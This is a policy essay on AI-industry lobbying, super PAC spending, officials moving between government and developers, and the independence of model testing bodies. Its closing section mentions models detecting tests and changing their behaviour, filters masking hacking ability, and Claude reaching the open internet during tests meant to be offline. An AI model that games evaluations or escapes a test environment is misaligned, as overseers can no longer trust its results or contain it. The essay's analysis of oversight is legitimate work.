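*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the best-known study of the question, found that lobbying campaigns usually fail. Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists sampled federal lobbying reports to choose 98 issues from the years around 2000, on subjects from health care to trade. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, worked out who was on each side, and followed the issues for up to four years. Policy did not change on about 60% of the issues. Differences in the two sides' resources explained less than 5% of the variation in their success.

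Baumgartner and colleagues attribute much of this to the status quo, which is far easier to defend than to change. Rich and poor groups also often end up on the same side, so disputes do not divide neatly by wealth. The finding may understate the influence of money, because existing policy already reflects whatever wealthy groups won in earlier decades, and a study that starts from lobbying reports will miss an issue that nobody thought worth raising.

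Applied to AI, the study weakens Public Citizen's claim that lobbyists stifled federal regulation. Congress doesn't act on most issues, so companies that want no federal law only need that to continue. But this inaction hurts them when they want Congress to pass something. Minkin found for Issue One that eight large technology companies spent a record $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. During that time, Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws that much of the industry wanted, but the Senate removed it.

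Lobbying can be profitable even if it rarely changes outcomes. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), the economist Karam Kang estimated how much energy companies' lobbying spending in 2007 and 2008 altered the chance that each federal energy policy proposed in those years would become law. The effect was real but very small. The average return on the spending was still over 130%, because the policies were worth so much to the companies.

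In a hypothetical case, a clause in a bill is worth $5 billion to a company, and $2 million of lobbying raises the chance that Congress adopts it by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected gain is $5 million, so the expected return is 150%, even though the lobbying will make no difference 999 times in 1,000. A well-run company would therefore lobby hard whether or not it expected to change the result, so heavy spending is mainly evidence that the stakes are high.

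A related dispute is whether clients pay lobbyists for knowledge or for connections. If they pay for knowledge, lobbying looks more like the expertise-sharing that defenders of the companies describe. Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi tested this in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), using American lobbying records from 1999 to 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to that politician's campaigns. When a politician changed committees, connected lobbyists tended to switch to the new committee's subjects, whereas specialists would be expected to stay with their own. The study did find some experts to whom politicians of both parties listened, but connections raised lobbyists' pay more consistently than expertise did.

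*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a senator fell by 24% when the senator left office. The lobbyists still knew as much about policy, so part of their fee must have been for the relationship. The study cannot show how much of the remaining three quarters paid for expertise and how much for other contacts.

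AI companies hire people whose backgrounds help them both explain a model's risks to a senator's staff and get the meeting. OpenAI is a client of the law firm DLA Piper. Bloomberg Government reports that the firm's head of AI policy was the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus. The firm also employs Richard Burr, a former senator who once chaired the Intelligence Committee. Anthropic's filing for early 2026 lists a new lobbyist who was a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025.

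None of this research covers AI, where officials start out knowing less and expertise may be worth more. The effect of AI lobbying so far is hard to judge, partly because companies lobby most when they are already in trouble. Anthropic's lobbying spending more than quadrupled in the year to the first quarter of 2026, when the company was fighting the Pentagon over the military use of its models. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that this spending set another record in the second quarter. The Commerce Department still forced Anthropic's most advanced models offline in June. The ban lasted less than three weeks, and the lobbying may have shortened it or had no effect.

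Issue One describes President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws as one of the industry's biggest wins and says the year's spending "paid off." The order gave many companies something they wanted, but it would probably have looked much the same if they had spent half as much on registered lobbyists. The administration already favoured light regulation, and investors such as David Sacks worked inside it.

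### Two networks of super PACs

Lobbyists try to influence sitting legislators, while a super PAC can try to replace them or make those who stay more careful.

The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sludge (2026) reported that by early 2026 the network was advertising a campaign fund of $125 million.

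It copied its method from the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, raised a very large sum before the 2024 elections, attacked candidates who favoured strict rules and rewarded friendly ones in both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Its most prominent target, Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, lost that year, and Fairshake claimed credit.

Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, was set up a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. Much of its support comes from Anthropic and people connected with the company, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. Earle (2026) reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that Anthropic itself has given $40 million in two gifts to Public First's affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action. Sledge reports that Anthropic's terms bar the nonprofit from spending the gifts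 on elections.

Even with that condition, a gift can free up other money for elections. For example, a nonprofit might have $10 million from other donors and plan to divide it equally between policy campaigns and elections. If a company then gives it $5 million for policy work only, the nonprofit can spend all of the original $10 million on elections and still keep its promise. Earle reports that Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee backing Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York. It could have done so without using Anthropic's gifts, but nonprofits of this kind do not have to name their donors, so outsiders cannot check.

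Sledge's analysis for The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

Meta runs separate super PACs and had set aside $65 million for them by early 2026, Sludge reported. One of them, Meta California, targets the state where many frontier AI bills begin. Totals that cover only congressional races leave out this kind of spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms, more than twice what AI super PACs later spent on House and Senate races. Part of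 the difference is the just over $20 million that Leading the Future still has, and Anthropic's restricted gifts may account for another large part.

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. In 2026 he sought the Democratic nomination for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary effectively decides the seat. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First supported him. In June he finished second to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher.

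Published totals for the contest differ. Stan puts Leading the Future's spending against Bores at more than $8.1 million and Public First's spending in his favour at about $15 million, for a total of about $23.1 million. Sledge, working from federal election records, gives $21.3 million for both networks. Earle puts spending by groups affiliated with Anthropic at $10 million. The gap of under $2 million between Stan's and Sledge's totals could come from different cut-off dates, or from money that Public First's nonprofit sent through other committees. Earle's figure is lower than Stan's $15 million, probably because it leaves out some of the groups that Stan included.

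By any of these counts, more AI money supported Bores than opposed him. The primary is therefore a poor example of an industry buying a seat, though Leading the Future and its critics both had reasons to present it as one. Leading the Future kept the author of a law it disliked out of Congress, but the race is also a poor example of voters rejecting AI regulation, because Lasher, whom the district will send instead, campaigned on AI safety too.

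Nobody knows whether Bores would have won if both networks had stayed out of the race. Field experiments suggest that campaign money can matter more in a primary than in a general election. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 such experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), and their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election was zero. They found more evidence of persuasion in primaries, where voters cannot choose by party. However, most of the experiments tested visits, phone calls and mail, whereas super PACs spend much of their money on advertising.

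Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." As a defeated candidate, he has some reason to say so. Still, any reporter covering the race could see from the $8 million of attacks on a state legislator that AI companies' backers were worried about his bill.

### The general election

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, Sledge found, but they mostly stayed out of close races in the autumn. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had by then spent $7.4 million on the general election and still held $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny. Its general election spending ended at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. Over the whole cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch, the writer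 Molly White's tracker.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told The Intercept that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centres and AI systems "that no one asked for." Voters did reject data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. But the pattern of spending also has a more ordinary explanation, which is that most congressional districts are safe for one party, so a group that wants to choose their members has to spend in the primary. Public hostility better explains why the network still had $34 million unspent a week before polling day.

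The competitive race that Leading the Future spent most on was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs put $4.8 million into supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The nickname shows that Andrews thought the data center issue would hurt Graham, but not that it decided the election. No Democrat had won a Senate race in South Carolina since 1998, which suggests that something much larger than AI was influencing voters.

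Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." But Stan, citing a tally by Fortune, reports that most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost. A poor election for Republicans overall fits the results better than a judgment on AI policy, because candidates backed by both sides of the AI debate lost.

Claimed success rates also need care, because a super PAC can raise its rate by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake's network told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races (about 92%). In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) separated the safe races from the competitive ones. Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million had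 gone to candidates who lost.

### Winning seats and deterring legislators

Spending in a safe seat doesn't change who wins, but it may still gain the spender access, because the new member knows who helped. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes another experiment, in which an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the people attending were campaign donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often for the donors. Getting a meeting doesn't guarantee a vote, and super PACs cannot legally give to candidates directly. Even so, a legislator has at least as much reason to meet a group that spent $500,000 on friendly advertisements as someone who gave $500.

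A super PAC can also deter legislators without winning a race or even spending money. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the super PACs linked to OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Suppose 100 legislators support a bill and a super PAC can afford to attack three. If it chose them at random, each would face a 3% risk and most would ignore it. If it always attacked the legislators who wrote the bill, they would be almost certain to face a well-funded opponent, while the other supporters would be safe. Few legislators know enough to write an AI bill, so frightening a handful of those who do could stop a bill from being written. The choice of Bores as a target fits that strategy.

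It is unclear whether the industry's spending has changed outcomes. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, four months after Leading the Future launched, and Illinois enacted a frontier AI law in July 2026, the month after Bores lost. The Illinois legislature normally finishes its session in May, so its members probably voted before they knew his result, but they had had most of a year to notice the network and its money. POGO, citing a count by the American Action Forum, reports that members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 AI bills, about half of which aim to reduce harms. But introducing a bill takes little effort, and the count can't include bills that members decided not to write.

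Candidates did not treat AI as a politically risky subject. Lasher and Andrews both raised AI or data centres in races where Leading the Future was spending heavily. In October, before the results were known, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The crypto industry's longer record is ambiguous. White argues that much of its super PACs' leverage in Congress rests on lawmakers' fear of them, and that the 2026 results have reduced it. The fear was plausible after Brown's defeat in 2024, but in 2026 the industry spent $64 million to stop him from returning to the Senate, and he won anyway. White infers the fear from the industry's conduct and victories and does not measure it, so a senator who voted for a crypto bill in 2025 may have done so out of fear of Fairshake or because they supported the bill.

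Campaign finance records cannot show whether the threat of super PAC spending has deterred legislators, because a super PAC whose threat works does not have to pay for an attack. Successive drafts of a bill could show it, if the sponsor removed a provision soon after a super PAC's warning and could give no other reason. So could testimony from a legislator who dropped a bill and was willing to explain why.

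## Whether staff who move between companies and government bend its decisions

Companies can also use jobs to influence officials. Research on lobbyists suggests that clients pay former officials partly for their contacts, but it doesn't show whether those officials favoured their future clients while in government. The question is pressing in AI because a few developers employ many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

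### What each explanation predicts

An official who hopes to work for a developer might go easy on it, or might be strict because the developer may prefer to hire someone who has found serious faults in its models. An official who came from industry might go easy on former colleagues out of loyalty, or might be better at finding faults because they know best where their old company's tests are weak.

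| Explanation | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| Officials favour future employers | Leniency towards the company that later hires them, especially when it is recruiting |
| Officials show off their skill | Stricter or more accurate work than their colleagues' before they leave |
| Officials make their knowledge scarce | Longer and more complicated rules |
| Arrivals bring loyalty | Milder treatment of the old employer than of its rivals |
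| Arrivals bring knowledge | More faults found, at the old employer as well as its rivals |

Officials who may later work in industry have a motive to write complicated rules, because the harder a rule is to understand, the more a company will pay someone who helped to write it. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) calls this "bureaucratic capital." The motive could produce entry-barrier capture, in which rules keep out new competitors, even if nobody at the agency wanted to help established firms.

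Several explanations can apply to the same person. A former Anthropic researcher who becomes an official might find fewer faults at Anthropic than colleagues do, but more at every other company. Averaged across all companies, the researcher would look unusually strict.

When a company hires officials who were lenient towards it, the cause of their leniency is hard to establish, because the company may have chosen people who already thought well of it. Ben Lourie found that stock analysts gave more favourable forecasts for their future employers in the year before they moved. "If your opinion isn't bullish, why would they hire you?" he asked in a 2017 review of the research by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

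### Evidence from patents, ratings and enforcement

The best evidence of favouritism comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann matched over a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015 with the careers of more than 10,000 examiners, about 1,000 of whom left to become patent practitioners. According to Chicago Booth, those who left had been 10% more likely to grant patents than their colleagues, and they granted 10% to 16% more to the companies that later hired them. The office approved 63% of all applications, so an increase of 10% to 16% would raise that rate to between 69% and 73%.

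Tabakovic and Wollmann then looked for signs that examiners were thinking about jobs. They assumed that people often want to live near their old university, and found that examiners were also more generous to companies there. Affection for the place might explain this, since Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Ryan Israelsen found that credit analysts who had moved away from their home state rated its bonds more leniently, which Kimberly Cornaggia attributes to happy memories. But Tabakovic and Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) reports that the patent effects were strongest in years when firms were actively hiring examiners, which happy memories would not explain. The patents in question also had broader claims and drew fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the examiners were not just recognising better inventions.

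Wollmann doubts that any company promises an examiner a job in return for patents, and thinks instead that examiners learn to keep their careers in mind. A Cato Institute brief on the study adds that law firms value experience at the agency for its own sake. The study therefore shows a shift towards the industry's interest, but not the intent that Carpenter and Moss require.

Credit rating agencies are private companies, but banks and investors rely on their ratings much as they would on a government official's. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that departing analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers by 0.18 to 0.23 notches on average. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A-minus to A, so this is equivalent to raising about one rating in five by one notch. Elisabeth Kempf studied analysts who left for investment banks and found that their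 ratings were more accurate overall than their colleagues'. Their ratings of the companies they were about to join were less accurate, but Kempf had few such cases and thinks the benefits may outweigh the harms.

Securities lawyers seem to have the opposite incentive to patent examiners. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) through 284 civil cases about false accounting, brought between 1990 and 2007. Those who left for private law firms had won tougher settlements than their colleagues. Lawyers based in Washington showed some sign of leniency. DeHaan told Chicago Booth that the ambitious lawyers might have picked the easiest cases or decided against pursuing certain companies, but the SEC doesn't release the data that would show this.

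Another study of the SEC suggests that the prospect of later jobs makes its lawyers more lenient. Joseph Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that the commission's lawyers filed more enforcement actions once they became subject to stricter limits on later employment, as Duchin and Wang report in their survey of the literature. Both results can be right, since a lawyer could bring fewer cases but fight hard in those that reach court.

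Duchin and Wang's draft study covers the heads of 50 federal agencies from 2000 to 2022. Agencies took 53% more enforcement actions under heads who had moved between business and government, and the dollar value of those actions was 486% higher. These heads also issued more new rules but no more deregulatory ones, and were roughly 45% to 60% more likely to oversee unusually complicated rules. One settlement with a large bank can exceed years of ordinary fines, so the dollar figure warrants caution. The draft also gives inconsistent sample sizes, with roughly 500 regulators in one place and 1,338 in another.

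A bigger limitation for the AI debate is that the study measures an agency's total enforcement, so an agency head could double the total and still spare one prospective employer. The results count against the idea that people with business careers generally regulate less, but they do not rule out favours to particular companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann's study can detect such favours because it tracks individual decisions about each company.

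### Why the results differ

Two conditions seem to matter most: how much one official can decide alone, and what a future employer can see of the decision.

| Official | Control over the decision | Likely employer | What the employer sees | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiner | Large | Applicant or its law firm | Each grant or refusal | Lenient to future employers |
| Securities lawyer | Shared with supervisors and courts | Defence law firm | Settlements and skill in court | Mostly tougher |
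| Rating analyst | Shared with a committee | Bank or rated company | Ratings and later corrections | More accurate overall, generous to future employers |
| Agency head | Broad, but through many staff | Many kinds of company | The agency's general record | More enforcement |

A company seeking a patent benefits directly from a lenient examiner and can see who approved its application. A law firm gains little from a lenient SEC lawyer, because its clients pay for defence against the SEC and will pay more if the SEC is formidable. A tough SEC lawyer therefore increases demand for the firm's services while showing their own talent.

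Like patent examiners, staff at an AI testing body deal with companies that may later hire them, and the developer learns far more about their work than the public does. But developers also employ people to break their own models, so an official who found a dangerous flaw would be showing a skill that developers pay for. The temptation to favor a developer is probably greatest in decisions that don't require that skill, such as whether to describe a flaw as serious, repeat a failed test or publish a result. A tester could find every fault in a model and still earn the developer's goodwill by wording the report favorably.

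### From government to the companies

The most discussed recent move is that of Dean Ball, who was a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser and left the White House in August 2025. He joined OpenAI on 6 July 2026 to lead a new team called Strategic Futures (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). The team studies the risks of frontier AI and how laboratories and governments should deal with each other. Ball had published his proposal for private regulators well before OpenAI hired him, so the company may have hired him for views he already held. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues suspected that companies do the same with academics. No evidence has come to light that Ball changed any part of the plan to suit OpenAI, which would be a much better reason to suspect a favour than the hiring itself.

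Chris Liddell's appointment is even harder to explain as a delayed reward. Anthropic put him on its board in February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). Liddell was a deputy White House chief of staff until January 2021, the year Anthropic was founded, so he could not have done the company favours in office. He could offer it knowledge of Republican politics and a way to reach people in the new administration. If Anthropic wanted protection, it got little, because within weeks the Defense Department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk.

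Far more people have joined the industry from the Biden administration. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior Biden staff working at AI companies or related firms on 3 August. OpenAI had 22 of them, Anthropic 14 and Meta 9, according to Dardari. Several had worked on national security, including Katrina Mulligan, a former Defense Department official who now runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government, and Tarun Chhabra, who went from the National Security Council to Anthropic.

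The tracker also includes chipmakers, consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms, so many of the 98 never had any say over frontier models. Officials also tend to leave when the other party wins. Duchin and Wang found that regulators were about twice as likely to move to business if they did not support the incoming president's party, and that 64% of agency heads went into the private sector after leaving. The tracker doesn't compare AI companies with other growing industries, so it can't show whether they hired more former officials. The group behind it campaigns to keep these people out of important posts in a future Democratic administration. There is a risk that someone returning to government might bring loyalties acquired at OpenAI. But many of these jobs involve selling to the government, where a badly awarded contract is a greater danger than a weak safety rule.

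The case most relevant to oversight is that of Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), who later joined Anthropic. The Daily Beast listed her among the former Biden staff there. Under Kelly, the institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day in August 2024, and by the end of the year it had published a test of one model from each. This does not suggest that the institute favoured Anthropic, but two tests are too few to rule it out.

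In Britain the most prominent example is Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI in 2023 as prime minister. In October 2025, fifteen months after leaving office, he became a senior adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft. The committee that then vetted former ministers' jobs recognised a concern about unfair access to government, and advised him not to lobby the government on the companies' behalf for two years after leaving office, until July 2026. Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded. George Osborne, a former chancellor of the exchequer, joined OpenAI in December 2025 to lead its work with national governments. He had left the cabinet in 2016, before frontier AI was a subject of government policy.

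Serving officials may take a call from Sunak, as a former prime minister, when they would not take one from a small developer. This is a more likely problem than his having shaped the institute with a later job in mind. A body with no power to compel tests did suit the developers, but Sunak lost office in an election, and the Labour government that followed has also left the institute without statutory powers.

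### From the companies to government

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, started as director of CAISI on a Monday in April 2026, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was then fighting the administration in court, and that some senior White House figures had not known he had been selected.

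The Commerce Department gave a different account, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that it chose someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. The department thanked him for his willingness to serve and gave no reason except that it wanted to go in another direction. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), supports the account that the government hired Burns and then fired him.

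Both accounts agree that Burns had no time to make any decision that could have favoured Anthropic. The choice of other officials suggests that his removal had more to do with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic than with guarding against industry influence. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, used to be a managing director at Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. According to a report in The Information, cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the commerce secretary invited Kratsios to help manage CAISI around the time Burns was leaving. In October the administration planned to have three of CAISI's senior officials report to Kratsios and the national cyber director.

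The body also lost Burns's successor, Chris Fall, who unlike Burns had no industry ties. MeriTalk reported that Fall had come from a nonprofit research organisation and had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. He resigned after three months, and a Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. By November the body, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent head.

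UK AISI has recruited from developers since its first year and has kept some of those recruits in charge of its research. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had worked at OpenAI before that. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led governance work at OpenAI and in 2025 also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. Recruits like these can recognise a misleading test result because they have produced such tests themselves. They may also share assumptions with former colleagues that outsiders would question, which is a form of cultural capture. To tell expertise from capture, an observer would have to compare how they treat their former employers with how they treat other companies.

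David Sacks advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee, a temporary status that let him stay at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded. US law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless the government grants a waiver, for example because it judges the interest too small to affect their work. In 2025 the White House gave Sacks one waiver for cryptocurrency and another for AI, on the basis that he had sold or was selling most of his holdings in both. The New York Times reported that November that he still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI, and that his filings did not disclose the value of his remaining AI and cryptocurrency holdings. Sacks rejected the report, and his spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules.

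Outsiders can't see the value of Sacks's 449 investments, so they can't tell how much he stood to gain when he pressed for the removal of state AI laws. The number of investments is a poor guide, because 449 tiny stakes could be worth less than one large one. His dislike of regulation also seemed sincere and long predated the job. An investor who favours light rules and a convinced opponent of regulation would give the president the same advice, which is why conflict-of-interest law is based on holdings instead of motives.

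Sacks stepped down in March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, and joined the president's council of science advisers. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, left the White House in June to start an AI policy institution. Their influence may continue through Ryan Baasch, a National Economic Council official. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes him as carrying on their work at the White House, which included federal preemption of state AI laws.

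Critics see a similar problem in the Biden White House. Jason Matheny, who came from a think tank at Georgetown University and was a senior technology adviser from 2021 to 2022, used a little-known law to bring in staff with ties to a nonprofit. A major investor in Anthropic had funded the nonprofit, and the staff later promoted policies that Anthropic supported, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). When Matheny left the White House, Anthropic was barely a year old and had not released a product, so people who already worried about AI risk may have come to support the same policies independently of the company.

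### The missing record of decisions

None of these cases shows that a move changed a decision. Nobody appears to have published data linking an AI oversight body's decisions to the careers of the officials who made them, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did for patents.

In the United States, the public can no longer see most of the decisions themselves. CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by June 2026, when White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). The Associated Press confirmed in November that publication had stopped. New York's office and the EU's AI Office have hardly begun to enforce their rules.

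A useful dataset would have an entry for each choice an official made about a developer. At a testing body, those choices are which tests to run, how serious to rate each fault, what to leave out of the final report, and how much extra time or confidentiality to give the company. For a regulator, the dataset would also include investigations that officials considered and dropped, since deHaan could not see those at the SEC. Each entry would need the official's past employers, investments, job applications and job offers, with dates.

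A researcher could compare how the same official treated a future employer and its rivals, and check whether any difference grew as a job offer approached. The comparison would be more convincing if the agency assigned officials to developers at random, because otherwise a former Anthropic researcher might always get Anthropic's most difficult models. Independent experts could grade the same test results without knowing which company made the model. If they consistently rated faults as more serious than the official had, but only for the official's next employer, that would be strong evidence of favouritism.

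There are also too few evaluations. Suppose officials normally report a serious fault in half of their reviews, but those hoping for a job at the company do so in only 40%. By a standard calculation, a study would need nearly 400 reviews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If CAISI's 40 or so evaluations split into two groups of 20, the study could reliably detect only a fall from half to about one in eight or less. Records of individual tests would help, as would pooling data from several countries, although researchers would learn less from twenty tests of the same model than from one test each of twenty models.

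### What bans and divestment cost

Governments restrict these moves without waiting for such data. US law permanently bars former federal officials from representing a company before the government on a specific case or contract they personally handled. Senior officials may not contact their old agency on a company's behalf for one year, or two years for the most senior. The EU bars its senior officials from lobbying their old institution for a year. In Britain, former ministers must seek advice on new jobs for two years after leaving office, and since October 2025 the government can ask those who seriously break the rules to repay their severance pay.

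These rules mostly restrict whom former officials can contact rather than where they can work. A former CAISI official could join a developer at once and advise it on preparing for CAISI's next test, as long as someone else dealt with CAISI. The rules therefore limit the use of old connections more than they remove the hope of a job, which seems to have influenced the patent examiners.

A ban on taking the job itself would remove the hope of it for a while but cost far more. In a hypothetical case, a researcher could earn $600,000 a year at a developer or $180,000 at a government testing body. If two years in government led to a one-year ban on working for any developer, and the researcher could earn $200,000 elsewhere that year, the ban would cost the researcher $400,000. That is more than the $360,000 the government paid for both years' work, and it adds to the income given up while in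 office. UK AISI has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service and low for a frontier developer. Kempf and Wollmann disagree about how harmful the revolving door is, but both warn that restrictions could leave government with fewer good people to hire.

Asaf Eckstein, Ziv Granov and Ariel Shillo argue on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that restrictions on officials who move to companies should depend on the agency and the job. Of the 6,430 S&P 500 directors and executives they studied, 495 had worked in government. Only 128 of those had stayed in the same sector, and more than a third had waited less than two years between the two jobs. A general two-year ban would therefore have stopped many people who posed little risk to the agency they had left.

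For AI bodies, this suggests the longest bans for people who decide on penalties or the release of a model, and shorter ones for researchers who only run tests. Agencies could still require researchers to report job discussions with a developer as soon as they begin, and to stop working on that developer's models, as US law already requires of federal officials who are negotiating for work. This would be a small burden for the researcher but a larger one for a small agency, because there are so few frontier developers that one withdrawal can take a skilled tester off a large part of the work.

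Divestment rules can discourage applicants. Shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly, and an employee who leaves usually loses any shares not yet earned, which at a fast-growing developer may be worth many years of government pay. The US tax code lets officials who must sell an asset postpone the tax on their gains, but this doesn't make up for shares they never received. Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for his post, according to Ball, while Sacks kept an undisclosed amount of AI investments under a waiver and stayed for more than a year. A researcher deciding whether to leave a developer for CAISI would have to consider that Burns didn't keep his job even after selling his stock.

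## Whether testing bodies can be independent of the companies they test

Testers depend on developers for access to models, even if they have never worked for a developer and don't want to. UK AISI and CAISI have no legal power to demand a model, so developers could refuse to supply the models in which these bodies look for faults. This dependence becomes capture, in Carpenter and Moss's sense, only if companies use it to keep findings weak or secret.

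### What a tester has to ask for

Testers need access to a model before release, because afterwards any fault may already have reached millions of users. Developers keep adjusting a model until late in development, so outsiders often test a snapshot. UK AISI, for example, tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Opus 4.5. If the developer later changes the model, some of the results may no longer hold.

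The tester also needs a version of the model without safeguards. Companies add filters that block dangerous requests, and someone who sees only the filtered version can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or the filter is blocking it. Suppose a model can complete 40 of 100 hacking tasks, but its filter blocks all but one of those 40. The model would look almost harmless in a test of the public version, but anyone who stole it or got around the filter could use it to complete all 40.

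Internal documents matter because a model's good test results can be misleading. Its training data may have included the same problems, or it may have detected the test and changed its behaviour. To help rule out these explanations, testers would need the developer's records of training and of failed internal tests, which outsiders can get only from the company.

Testers also need computing power, because an AI agent may work through hundreds of steps in a single attempt and the tester has to repeat the attempt many times. Developers of closed models run them on their own computers and let testers send requests, so a developer can limit the number of attempts even if the tester owns plenty of machines. Finally, testers need permission to publish. A tester who has seen trade secrets will usually have promised confidentiality, and without an agreed right to publish, the tester may be able to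 tell only the developer what went wrong.

Both bodies have received most of these things from at least one developer:

| What the tester needs | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Often since mid-2024, by consent | By consent, under agreements signed since August 2024 |
| Versions without safeguards | Yes, including in July 2026 | Yes, from Anthropic in 2025 |
| Internal documents | Some, from Anthropic in 2025 | Some, from Anthropic in 2025 |
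| Computing power | A public budget, but closed models stay on systems the developer controls | The same, with a much smaller budget |
| Publication | Has published severe criticism of a named model | Stopped in June 2026 on White House orders |

The 2025 entries come from Anthropic's blog post about the joint work NIST announced that September. Anthropic said it gave both bodies unprotected versions of its models, documents about how its filters worked, and live data from those filters.

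A developer can stop supplying either body without breaking any law. When the US institute announced its first agreements in 2024, it said that OpenAI and Anthropic would provide major new models before and after release, but it did not say how either side could end the arrangement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had expanded its work with companies by May 2026. CAISI's director said the collaborations helped it "scale our work in the public interest."

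The terms are clearer for METR, a private nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline. It then gave METR wide access for eight weeks and allowed Anthropic staff to share confidential information. Both sides must agree to any extension, so Anthropic can let the access lapse. A tester on such terms may be deciding how harshly to write about a developer while that developer decides whether to renew its access.

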